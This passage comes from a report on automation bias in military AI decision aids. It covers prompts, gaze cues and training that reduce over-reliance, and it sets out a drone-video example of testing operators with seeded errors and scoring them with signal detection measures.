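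Jovchevski and colleagues do not test either tool in their paper, and they acknowledge several ways in which the tools could fail. People may answer prompts mechanically, as they do with many checklists. Operators may not have time to reflect. Too many defeaters could overload people, or teach them to click the warnings away. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that a language model could ask less predictable questions and respond to what the operator writes, which might prevent a routine from forming. They also warn that the user and the model may adapt to each other until the exchange becomes superficial.

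Even an accurate defeater would produce many false warnings. Suppose it appears for 60 per cent of wrong firing recommendations and 5 per cent of right ones. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, it will appear for 12 wrong recommendations and 49 right ones, so about four in five warnings will be false. The warnings still help the operator a lot, because those 61 cases include 12 of the 20 errors, but only if the operator checks each one instead of automatically holding fire.

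A defeater also needs access to the contrary evidence. Software that searched only the official target database would have missed the changes at the school site in Minab, which an analyst had recorded in a separate tool. It might still have warned that the entry was years old, which would have been reason to look for a newer image. Linking the database to the analyst's tool would probably have helped more than any prompt about the dangers of trusting AI.

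### A 10-second prompt in a 60-second engagement

Suppose an aircraft will be overhead in 60 seconds. The software takes five seconds to label it "hostile", and a missile needs 20 seconds to reach it at a safe distance, so the operator has 35 seconds to decide. Reading the label and the track takes five seconds, looking up the transponder code takes another five, comparing it with the flight schedule takes ten, and calling the aircraft by radio takes 15. These checks use all 35 seconds. The table shows the effect of adding a prompt that takes ten seconds to deal with.

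| Task | No prompt | General question | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the label and track | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Deal with the prompt | None | 10 s | 10 s |
| Look up the transponder code | 5 s | 5 s | Included in the prompt |
| Compare it with the schedule | 10 s | 10 s | Included in the prompt |
| Call the aircraft | 15 s | No time | 15 s |
| Time left | 0 s | 5 s | 5 s |

Answering the general question takes ten seconds and leaves the operator no time for the radio call, the only check that could bring in new information. Reading the counter-evidence also takes ten seconds, but it saves 15 seconds of searching, so the operator still has time for the call.

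Suppose, using invented figures, that checking the screen catches 40 per cent of the software's errors and a radio call catches half of the rest. An operator who does both without a prompt catches 70 per cent. If the general question improves the screen check enough to catch 50 per cent, but the operator no longer makes the call, the total falls to 50 per cent. If the counter-evidence brings the same improvement and the operator still makes the call, the total rises to 75 per cent. Any prompt can displace a better check, as the general question does here, and a trial without a realistic time limit would not reveal it.

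Under management by exception, the missile launches when the 35 seconds run out unless the operator stops it, so a prompt that covers the screen also uses up time for a veto. Pausing the countdown would preserve the operator's time to veto, but might delay a justified shot until it is too late. Designers could avoid much of the problem by showing prompts earlier, for example when an aircraft enters the area, before anyone has proposed shooting at it.

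They also need to limit how often prompts appear. With one track a minute, a ten-second prompt on every track takes up ten minutes an hour. If prompts appear only when the software recommends firing and the evidence conflicts, they may take up less than a minute an hour, and the operator is more likely to read them.

### Cues that depend on where the operator looks

A gaze-based cue uses a camera to detect whether the operator has looked at something important, and draws attention to it only if they have not. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested one on 25 students who had military training or ties, mostly from an officer-training programme. Each student protected a convoy by directing three simulated drone operators and calling for help from other units. If the student did not look at the relevant part of the map within three seconds of a lost drone, a failed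 communication link or a delayed strike, a message appeared or a box changed colour or flashed.

Students scored better with the cues on a scale that combined the convoy's surviving health, the time taken and the number of late strikes reported. The improvement was significant only among those who did the session without cues first. Practice could explain this more simply than the cues failing to help beginners. If the cues and an hour's practice each added ten points, students who got the cues in their second session would improve by 20 points. Those who got them in their first would lose the cues just as they gained the practice, so their scores would stay level. The two groups' results fit that pattern. Because the order varied between students, practice alone does not explain the average benefit of the cues, but with so few students, the size of that benefit is still very uncertain.

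The cues did not significantly change how long students took to make their first decision after an interruption. Nobody complained that the cues were annoying, and 88 per cent of students reported not noticing them. However, the researchers had to discard two students' sessions with cues because the eye tracker did not calibrate properly. The tracker also covered only the main map, and a crew in a moving vehicle would be harder to track.

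This experiment studied missed events rather than wrong advice. The cues helped students notice changes that the software had already detected, so they can't help with a drone that the software has classified as a bird. They may even make operators more likely to miss such a drone, an omission error, if operators come to believe that the system will alert them to anything they overlook. An operator who looks at the transponder code without taking it in also gets no cue.

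A designer could use the same camera to target automation bias. Before accepting a keypress to fire, the console could check whether the operator has looked at the code, altitude and flight schedule, and highlight any they have missed. The software would not need to detect that its own label was wrong. The cue could improve discrimination if the missed evidence is clear, and operators who had already checked everything would lose no time.

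### Practice with machine failures

Letting people experience a machine's failures reduces over-reliance much more than telling them it can fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated life-support system with software that diagnosed faults. All were told that the software could be wrong, but only some saw it make wrong diagnoses during training. Those who did later checked more of the information needed to verify its advice, though still not all of it.

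The researchers measured complacency by recording what people looked up, which is better than asking how much they trusted the software. When the software eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it tended to have checked the least. However, most of the 24 participants avoided the mistake, so the study provides little evidence of how far the training reduces errors. More checking also doesn't guarantee that people will recognise a wrong diagnosis.

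The failures used in training need to resemble those in the field. Practice with wrong labels may teach a crew to examine labels, but not to look for objects that have no label. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. They also found that two-person crews did no better than people working alone, so a second operator is not an adequate substitute for training.

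Realistic failure rates make training slow. With one track a minute and an error rate of 2 per cent, a crew would meet about one error an hour. Instructors can raise the rate to 20 per cent, or 12 errors an hour, to give crews much more practice in recognising errors, but crews may then leave the simulator expecting one label in five to be wrong. A sensible course would begin with frequent errors, explain each one, and finish with long sessions at the real rate, including some with no errors. Instructors should penalise needless overrides throughout, because otherwise the course will mostly teach crews to distrust the system.

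Training can also teach people when to leave the machine alone. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who are told to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably, and manual corrections make crashes more likely. Kahn argues that militaries are unusually well placed to shape how people use AI because they control training, testing and procedures. For example, an army can make its operators practise every month rather than only publishing advice, as a company might for its customers.

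Regular practice matters because months of correct outputs in the field can weaken what crews learned in training. Practice requires no new software, but it takes crews away from their duties. Instructors also have to keep up with each software update, because a crew trained on last year's errors may look for mistakes that the software no longer makes.

### Accountability for accuracy

People may check more carefully if they expect to explain their decisions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held participants in a flight simulation accountable for different parts of their work. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for the tracking task, keeping a marker on target, did not reduce these errors, evidently because participants put their effort into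 whatever they expected to be asked about.

The result does not transfer easily to professionals. In their 1998 study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no difference. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Perhaps professionals are so used to scrutiny that an extra warning adds little. The pilots who felt accountable may also have been more careful to begin with, in which case a commander could not produce the same effect with an order.

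Accountability can also make people use more information without using it better. In *Accountability* (1989), Tetlock and Boettger found that people who had to justify their predictions gave more weight to both relevant and irrelevant facts. An operator who fears an inquiry might examine every detail of a track and then hold fire because of an irrelevant one.

Rules for explaining decisions can also encourage operators to accept a machine's recommendations. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that disagreeing takes more effort if people must write a lengthy justification whenever they reject a recommendation. An operator who can approve a strike with one keypress but needs five minutes to refuse it has a good reason to approve. Requiring explanations only for approvals would instead encourage operators to reject recommendations.

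Under a fairer rule, operators would give a short reason for a random sample of both approvals and refusals, and reviewers would judge them on whether the evidence available at the time supported the decision. If a reason takes 30 seconds to record and tracks arrive once a minute, recording one for every track would take up half of each hour, while doing so for one track in 20 would take 90 seconds an hour. In an urgent engagement, operators could record the reason afterwards. Reviewers would have to include decisions that turned out well, because an operator who approved a correct recommendation without looking at the evidence may do the same with a wrong one.

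## Building a test that exposes over-reliance

To identify operators who approve the machine's outputs without checking them, reviewers must know which outputs were wrong. In the field, reviewers often learn this late or never, so testers deliberately insert errors, called seeded errors, to see whether the operator catches them.

Suppose an army has to choose between two interfaces for software that analyzes video from a surveillance drone. The software draws a red box round any vehicle it classifies as a rocket launcher. The camera stays on each place for 20 seconds, and the operator has to report any launcher there before the drone moves on. The software makes a mistake at about one place in 100.

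### The decision and the harmful errors

The testers should start with the operator's decision, here whether to report a launcher, and the mistakes that would do the most harm. If the software boxes a farm lorry and the operator reports it, someone may bomb the lorry. If the software misses a launcher and the operator does too, the launcher may fire on a base.

*Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022) advises the US Army to base its test questions on the benefits developers promise, the problems similar tools have caused, and the conditions in which the new tool is likely to fail. For the drone software, testers might ask whether operators report launchers sooner, whether they accept boxes without checking, and how they cope with vehicles under trees.

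The testers also have to decide beforehand what counts as catching an error. They need to count how often operators leave correct output alone as well as how often they catch errors, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues. Otherwise an operator who reported nothing would get a perfect score on wrong boxes.

### The comparison conditions

The test needs operators watching plain video without the software, the software alone, and operators using each of the two interfaces. The operators without the software show whether people can catch the seeded errors unaided. If they find 90 per cent of the launchers that the software leaves unboxed, and operators with the first interface find only 55 per cent, the software and its interface have made people worse at finding them. If both groups find 55 per cent, the launchers were hard to see.

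Running the software without an operator takes almost no effort, but the testers should do it on ordinary footage, because they have set the software's accuracy themselves on seeded footage.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so each interface needs its own trial. If an interface adds both a clearer map and the red boxes, Roth and colleagues' approach would be to test the map alone, the boxes alone and the two together, so that testers can tell which of them helped.

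### A long run of correct outputs

Operators should work with the software for a long time before the first seeded error, since people stop checking only after the software has been right for a while. During this period, the testers would use footage that the software classified correctly. Working through a thousand places would take about five and a half hours, which the testers could spread over several days.

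Test designers don't always allow for this. *Improving Evaluation and System Design Through the Use of Off-Nominal Testing* (Foyle and Hooey, 2003) describes two teams testing systems that alert users to danger. One team put an alert in every trial and the other in about 90 per cent of them, to avoid wasting simulator time, so participants had every reason to expect an alert. Foyle and Hooey recommend making 80 to 90 per cent of trials normal, so that people use the system as they usually would instead of helping to debug it. Even an error in 10 per cent of trials is ten times the drone software's error rate, so the long run has to come first.

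Operators should get the same training they would get in the field, including any practice with machine failures, but they shouldn't rehearse the specific surprises planned for the test. In Foyle and Hooey's studies of pilots taxiing at airports, pilots would have started watching for aircraft cutting across their route if it had happened more than two or three times a day.

### Wrong flags and missing flags

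Testers need to seed both wrong flags and missing flags, because an interface that helps with one may not help with the other. The operator must be able to detect every seeded error from evidence on the screen. Each seeded error also needs a similar case in which the software is right, so that operators can't do well just by distrusting it.

| Seeded error | Evidence on the screen | Similar case with correct output |
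|---|---|---|
| A box round a lorry carrying pipes | Workers are unloading the pipes | A box round a launcher with its crew beside it |
| A box round a burnt-out launcher | It has no wheels and is cold on the thermal image | A box round a launcher with a warm engine |
| No box on a launcher under trees | Its tubes are visible for eight seconds | No box on a timber lorry under trees |
| A box on one launcher but not on its neighbour | Both are in plain view | A box on a launcher but not on the fuel lorry beside it |

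The best source of seeded errors is the software's own record of mistakes, because operators can sometimes recognise artificial ones. Airport X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into images of passengers' bags, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some of the resulting images look artificial, which could undermine the method. On the drone screen, a false box should have the same line, colour and confidence score as a real one. If every wrong box showed 60 per cent confidence and every correct one 95, operators would soon learn to check the number instead of the vehicle.

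A test with frequent errors can still expose severe over-reliance. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists received wrong AI advice on 12 of 40 mammograms. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), very experienced readers gave the correct rating 82 per cent of the time when the advice was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong, while inexperienced readers fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Accuracy dropped this far even though nearly a third of the advice was wrong, so a bad result from such a test is convincing evidence of over-reliance. A good result is much weaker evidence against it, because the frequent errors may have kept people alert.

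### Workload, time limits and degraded video

The drone operators should also do the other work they have on a real shift, such as answering radio calls, keeping a log and perhaps watching a second video feed. They should have the real 20-second limit too, especially since Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology experts depended more on AI advice when time was short.

Some of the video should be dusty, shaky or missing frames. The testers have to degrade footage as often when the system's output is correct as when it is wrong, or bad video will become a clue that the output is wrong. They should also check that the evidence is still visible in the degraded footage.

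Testers can also change events during the task. In Roth and colleagues' trial design for a helicopter landing aid, the landing zone comes under fire from a new direction two minutes before touchdown, after the pilot has chosen where to land. Members of the test team play the crew chief and the ground commander from a script. For the drone, a scripted headquarters could ask for a report on a bridge just as an unboxed launcher appears at the edge of the picture.

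Testers should normally wait until the end of the test to tell operators which answers were right. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on searching for rare and more common targets. People were much more reluctant to say that a target was present when targets were rare, and the difference was larger in experiments that gave feedback after every trial. Drone operators seldom get such immediate feedback in real work, for example on whether a distant lorry was a launcher.

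Participants in the final test should be trained drone operators. Because qualified aircrew are scarce, Roth and colleagues accept civilian or student pilots in early trials on desktop computers, with military pilots, full simulators and real flights later. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how much the rarity of targets changed their willingness to report one. That makes students more useful for finding obvious interface flaws, but they may not recognize a launcher under a net.

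### The rarity problem

Suppose the army wants 95 per cent confidence that operators miss fewer than 5 per cent of the software's errors. If they missed exactly 5 per cent, the chance of catching 59 errors in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 per cent. The shortest sufficient test therefore contains 59 errors, and operators must catch them all. At the real error rate of one in 100, including that many errors would take 5,900 places, or nearly 33 hours of video.

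Even very good operators would probably fail this test. If they miss only 2 per cent of errors on average, they have a 30 per cent chance of catching all 59. The testers can allow a few misses and keep the same level of confidence if they make the test longer.

| Misses allowed | Errors needed | Places at one error in 100 | Chance of passing if operators truly miss 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 5,900 | 30% |
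| 1 | 93 | 9,300 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 12,400 | 55% |
| 5 | 208 | 20,800 | 76% |

These numbers apply separately to wrong flags and missing flags. A mix of fifty-nine errors could include only a handful of missing flags, too few to reliably estimate how often operators overlook an unboxed launcher.

Showing that an interface is bad takes far fewer errors. If operators miss four errors out of 20, that is enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they miss more than 5 per cent. If they really miss 40 per cent, as Skitka's students did with unannounced events, they will miss at least four of the 20 about 98 per cent of the time. A force can therefore reject poor designs in an afternoon and run the long test only on the remaining ones.

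Seeding errors more often would shorten the test. With an error at one place in ten, 59 errors take 590 places and a little over three hours. But people find common targets more easily than rare ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did.

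Seeded targets also improve people's search for other targets like them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a rare T or O among similar shapes, with extra displays mixed in that always contained a target. When all the extra targets were the same letter, students got better at finding that letter in the ordinary displays but no better at finding the other one. In a later eye-tracking experiment, four-fifths of the extra targets were one letter, and people tended to look first at shapes that resembled it.

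A drone test full of unboxed launchers under trees would therefore probably overstate how well operators find such launchers in the field. It would also provide very little evidence about launchers disguised as buses. Varying the errors helps fill that gap but doesn't correct the overstatement.

### One surprise for each operator

A test can also give many operators one surprise each, after a long run without errors. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, pooled 25 flight-simulator studies of unexpected events, such as another aircraft on the runway. Pilots missed 48 per cent of events that were the first or only surprise in a study, but 29 per cent of later ones.

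The difference appeared only for events outside the window, where misses fell from 50 to 23 per cent. Inside the cockpit, pilots missed 41 per cent both times. Part of the gap outside may come from a navigation display that drew pilots' eyes down and was more common in the first-surprise studies. A drone operator sees all the evidence on a screen, so the first surprise may matter less than the overall figures suggest, though a miss rate of 41 per cent is still high.

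A real surprise yields only one result per person, as Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009) note in *Predicting the Unpredictable*. If ten operators each face one missing flag and all ten catch it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent would take 59 operators, more than many specialist units have, and no misses.

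Foyle and Hooey combine the two approaches. They put mildly or moderately disruptive errors among the normal trials and save one highly disruptive failure for the end, so that it can't affect the other trials. In one of their simulations, the captain's head-up display showed a wrong taxi route while the map that both pilots could see showed the right one. The failure caused friction in the cockpit, and one first officer sharply told the captain to communicate more. An interview afterwards can reveal why people missed such a failure, even when there are too few results for statistics.

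High-fidelity simulators are the best place to test failures that would be too dangerous in the air, such as a false launcher during a real attack. They are expensive, so designers may want to eliminate weak layouts first. Wickens and colleagues built a computer model that predicts whether a pilot will look at an unexpected event in time, based on how noticeable, expected and important it is and how far the eyes have to move. Its predictions for six conditions all came within 14 percentage points of the pooled simulator results. A similar model might predict how often drone operators overlook an unboxed launcher, but not how often they look at a boxed lorry and trust the box.

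### Seeding during routine work

Airports have seeded errors into live work for years. The X-ray machine occasionally adds a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million of these images, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The machines added a threat to 2.9 per cent of bag images.

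Buser and colleagues found that about 100 seeded images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that the images weren't too easy. This means that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, and the rest was chance. Screeners who did well on the seeded images also did better in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79 per cent of the real items, a lower rate than for the seeded ones, so the seeded images were useful for comparing screeners but overstated how well they all detected real items.

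At the same rate, the drone operators would see about five seeded errors an hour and reach 100 after 19 hours of watching, a small part of a month's work. The software would be in normal use throughout. The army could also copy the covert tests by parking a decoy launcher on a training range under the drone's route.

Routine seeding can also distort the results. The airport's screeners got better at finding the seeded images over the four years, but perhaps partly because they had come to recognise them. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images once the average detection rate approaches 90 per cent. The airport data also lacked a usable count of false alarms. Prepared images of whole bags, some of them harmless, would provide one, as the correct cases do in the drone test.

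Seeding is also not a substitute for a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a 2016 study, found that inserting known cases did not improve cancer detection over having two people read each scan.

### The sample needed to compare two interfaces

Comparing the two interfaces requires more wrong flags than testing one of them against a fixed limit. Suppose operators follow 18 per cent of wrong flags with the first interface and 9 per cent with the second. These rates are close to those estimated for civilians and cadets in the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, counting only rounds with wrong advice. The published figures, 9.0 and 3.9 per cent, are shares of all rounds with AI advice. The testers need about 225 independent wrong flags per interface to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 per cent significance level. If one place in 100 produces an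 error, each interface must be tested on 22,500 places, or 125 hours of video.

Results from the same operator are not independent, because a careless operator is likely to follow several wrong flags. If each operator sees *m* wrong flags and the correlation between one person's results is *r*, the testers have to multiply the sample size needed for independent results by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. The table assumes *r* = 0.1.

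| Wrong flags per operator | Wrong flags per interface | Operators per interface |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 225 |
| 5 | 315 | 63 |
| 10 | 428 | 43 |
| 20 | 653 | 33 |

Showing each operator five wrong flags instead of one cuts the number of operators needed per interface by 162. Going from ten to 20 cuts it by only ten and makes the errors less surprising. If the correlation is 0.3, a test with ten wrong flags per operator would need 84 operators instead of 43, so a small pilot study to estimate the correlation is well worth running.

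Having every operator use both interfaces usually reduces the number of people needed, because it removes many of the differences between operators from the comparison. But an operator who has met ten errors with the first interface will be looking for errors with the second. Half the operators should therefore start with each interface, and the testers should also compare the interfaces using only the first sessions.

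Testers need far fewer operators to detect larger differences. To tell 50 from 23 per cent, they would need about 49 operators per interface, with one surprise per operator. An army that can't recruit hundreds of operators can still find out whether one interface is far worse than the other, but a result of "no significant difference" would not show that the two are equally good.

### Ethics and safeguards

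The main ethical problem in a simulator is that testers must conceal a planned failure for it to surprise operators. Operators can agree beforehand to a test that may include unannounced failures, and the testers can explain everything afterwards. The explanation should include the software's real error rate, because an operator who has just seen it fail at one place in ten might otherwise reject good warnings at work.

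In a live system, a seeded error could kill someone. The airport's procedure is a starting point for reducing that risk. Screeners knew that the machines were inserting images of artificial threats, and they learned whether a threat was artificial as soon as they reported it. If it was, they had to examine the bag again with the artificial image removed, in case the bag also contained a real threat.

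The camera may have moved on before the drone operator can look again, so a second person should watch the unaltered video whenever seeding is on. The system should also stop any report of a seeded launcher at the operator's console, before it reaches anyone who could order a strike. Relying on headquarters to recognise the report as a test would add another human check that could fail.

Testers need to take particular care when seeding missing flags. They should insert a picture of a launcher into an empty field and leave it unboxed. Deleting the box from a real launcher would be easiest, but if the operator then misses the launcher, the testers have hidden a real threat. For a wrong flag, they should insert both the lorry and the box, rather than mark a real lorry with a driver inside. Commanders should switch seeding off during an attack or whenever someone could fire on the basis of the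 feed. Many units would be safer seeding only the recorded video that crews review between flights.

Telling operators about the seeding creates a different danger, because they may assume a real launcher is a test. Buser and colleagues describe a related problem: screeners may wrongly treat a bag as safe once the machine indicates that it contains no seeded threat. Operators need a firm rule to treat every launcher as real until the console identifies it as a test, and to keep searching after it does.

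Commanders will also want to use the scores to judge individuals. The European Union requires extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their results. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences. At the airport they studied, reaching that level took an average of 214 seeded images per screener. A drone operator would need to watch for about 41 hours to see that many, so if a commander disciplines someone after one bad shift, with perhaps 40 seeded errors, the low score may mostly reflect bad luck.

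## Scoring the test

A force can still draw the wrong conclusions from a long test with many seeded errors if it scores the test badly. Each output from the drone software is either right or wrong, and the operator either follows or overrides it. Following the software means reporting a launcher when it draws a red box and reporting nothing when it doesn't.

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
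| Operator follows | Correct result | Uncaught error |
| Operator overrides | Needless override | Caught error |

### Separate rates for right and wrong outputs

Suppose two operators each see 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and each overrides 100. The first overrides 80 wrong outputs and 20 right ones. The second overrides 10 wrong outputs and 90 right ones, as would be expected from choosing at random. Both agree with the software 90 per cent of the time. To tell them apart, testers need the share of wrong outputs that each operator overrode (80 and 10 per cent) and the share of right ones (about 2 and 10 per cent).

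A combined score can make a remedy look better at helping operators catch errors than it is. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not significantly change how often people overrode the AI when it was wrong, which was 40.0 per cent of the time without them and 37.7 per cent with them.

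Researchers don't always report both over-reliance and under-reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure appropriate reliance on AI. Thirteen reported a rate of over-reliance, but only eight reported a rate of under-reliance.

Following an output is often weak evidence of reliance. If an operator has already spotted a launcher when the box appears, reporting the launcher does not show that the operator relied on the box. Counting such cases as refusals to rely is just as wrong, and it inflated the West Point cadets' reported rate of algorithm aversion. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore limits its measures of appropriate reliance to cases in which the person and the machine initially disagreed.

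Testers should still count every wrong output when judging whether the system is safe. If an operator would have mistaken the burnt-out launcher for a working one even without the box, the software did not cause the mistake, but someone may still bomb a wreck with people standing beside it.

### Discrimination and suspicion

Suppose operators with interface A catch 60 per cent of the software's errors and needlessly override 5 per cent of its correct outputs. With interface B, they catch 80 per cent and needlessly override 15 per cent. B's operators may be better at recognising errors, or they may just be more suspicious.

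Signal detection theory separates these explanations. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as whether people could hear a faint tone. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people overseeing AI. In the drone test, a hit is a caught error and a false alarm is a needless override. The hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F* are *d* and *f* in the earlier formula for joint accuracy.

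The theory assumes that each output makes the operator suspicious to some degree. Suspicion varies from case to case along a bell curve, but on average it is higher when the output is wrong. The operator overrides an output whenever suspicion exceeds some threshold. Two measures follow:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]/2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean. Half the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84 per cent lies below a point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the commands for common software. In Excel, the function is NORMSINV.

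The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion aroused by wrong outputs and the average aroused by right ones. When d′ is zero, the operator cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. The second, c, is where the threshold sits relative to the midpoint between those averages. An operator with a positive c is reluctant to override, while one with a negative c overrides readily.

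| Interface | *H* | *F* | z(*H*) | z(*F*) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −1.64 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.84 | −1.04 | 1.88 | 0.10 |

Operators tell correct outputs from errors almost equally well with both interfaces. They catch more errors with B only because they distrust it more. If A's operators lowered their threshold to 0.10, they would also catch about 80 per cent of errors and needlessly override about 15 per cent of correct outputs. The army might achieve that by changing the operators' instructions, without buying B.

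Overall accuracy would not have revealed this, and its ranking of the interfaces would have depended on how many errors the testers seeded. If a tenth of the outputs are wrong, operators are right 91.5 per cent of the time with A and 84.5 per cent with B. If half are wrong, they are right 77.5 per cent of the time with A and 82.5 per cent with B.

The distinction also affects which remedy to choose. Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their threshold has moved rather than because they see faults less well. If the same happened to drone operators, reminding them of the consequences of missing an error might help, but a sharper picture might not.

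### The best level of suspicion

More suspicion can be an improvement. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which uses the theory to model autonomous weapons, explains that the best threshold depends on how common the signal is, how well the observer can tell signal from noise, and how serious each of the two mistakes is relative to the other.

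Suppose one output in 100 is wrong and d′ is 1.9. If an uncaught error is 50 times as bad as a needless override, the best value of c is about 0.36, between A's and B's. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the best value rises to about 2.4, and an ideal operator would catch only 7 per cent of errors, because overriding more often would add more needless overrides than caught errors. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates losses from relying on the machine too much or too little from losses from failing to tell cases apart.

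The best operator also uses two thresholds for reporting a launcher, one where the software draws a box and another where it doesn't, according to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023). Boxed places are more likely to contain a launcher, so the operator should need less further evidence to report one there. Testers should therefore calculate *H* and *F* separately for boxed and unboxed places.

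*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows that a test of accuracy alone can miss a bias in people's answers. In the experiment, 290 people saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone, some used one of three designs that gave recommendations from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and some could explore the evidence with an AI that made no recommendation. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. But all three designs with a recommendation made people readier to say the theme was present, while people using the design without one had about the same threshold as those working alone.

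Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, but it was not clearly harmful, because people without AI were reluctant to say that a theme was present and the shift moved them towards neutral. It would be more worrying if "present" meant "hostile". People who knew more about the task were better at telling whether a theme was present, but they did not have a different threshold for saying so. This suggests that skill may not protect operators from the shift, although the participants were members of the public.

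### Limits of d′ and c

The near-tie between A and B depends on the assumption that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong outputs. If the spreads differ, d′ can change when only the threshold has moved. A test in which operators only follow or override cannot check this assumption. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that confidence ratings can, because each confidence level provides another threshold and therefore another pair of rates. If they had time, drone operators could rate each decision from "certainly a launcher" to "certainly not".

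A second difficulty arises when an operator catches every error, because the hit rate is then 1 and z(1) is infinite. One common correction adds 0.5 each to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 each to the counts of wrong and right outputs. An operator who catches ten errors out of ten then has a hit rate of 10.5/11, or about 95 per cent. Testers will often need this correction, since they can show each operator only a few errors before the operator starts to expect them.

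### Ratios for cases of disagreement

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two ratios for scoring tests in which a person decides alone, sees the machine's advice and then makes a final decision. Both ratios leave out cases in which the person's first decision matched the advice.

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those in which the person was wrong and the advice was right.
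- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, out of those in which the person was right and the advice was wrong.

In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Explanations raised RAIR from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent but had no significant effect on RSR. RSR was high, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

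Signal detection theory suggests otherwise. In a yes-or-no task, RSR is the hit rate for cases of disagreement, and 1 − RAIR is the false-alarm rate. The table applies the formulas to the average ratios from this experiment and from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes.

| Data | RSR | RAIR | d′ | c |
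|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, no explanations | 71.9% | 29.6% | 0.04 | −0.56 |
| Hotel reviews, with explanations | 69.5% | 38.9% | 0.23 | −0.40 |
| Average of ten datasets | 80% | 34% | 0.43 | −0.63 |

Without explanations, people kept their own answer in 72 per cent of disagreements when the AI was wrong and in 70 per cent when it was right. They were stubborn rather than discerning. Explanations seem to have helped a little, but d′ remained very low. (Berger and colleagues count following right advice as a hit, so c has the opposite sign in their paper.)

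The ratios still show which mistake a change affected. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations without them, but a lower RSR than no explanations. A tester who looked only at RAIR would have seen an improvement and missed the lower RSR.

The main drawback, as Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge, is that asking for a first answer can change how much people rely on the advice. The drone screen shows the box from the start, so hiding it to get a first answer would mean testing a different interface. Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the missing first answers from people who did the task without AI. The drone test already has such a group, the operators who watch plain video, but their results can show only how often operators would have been right, not what a particular operator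 would have decided.

### How operators reached their decisions

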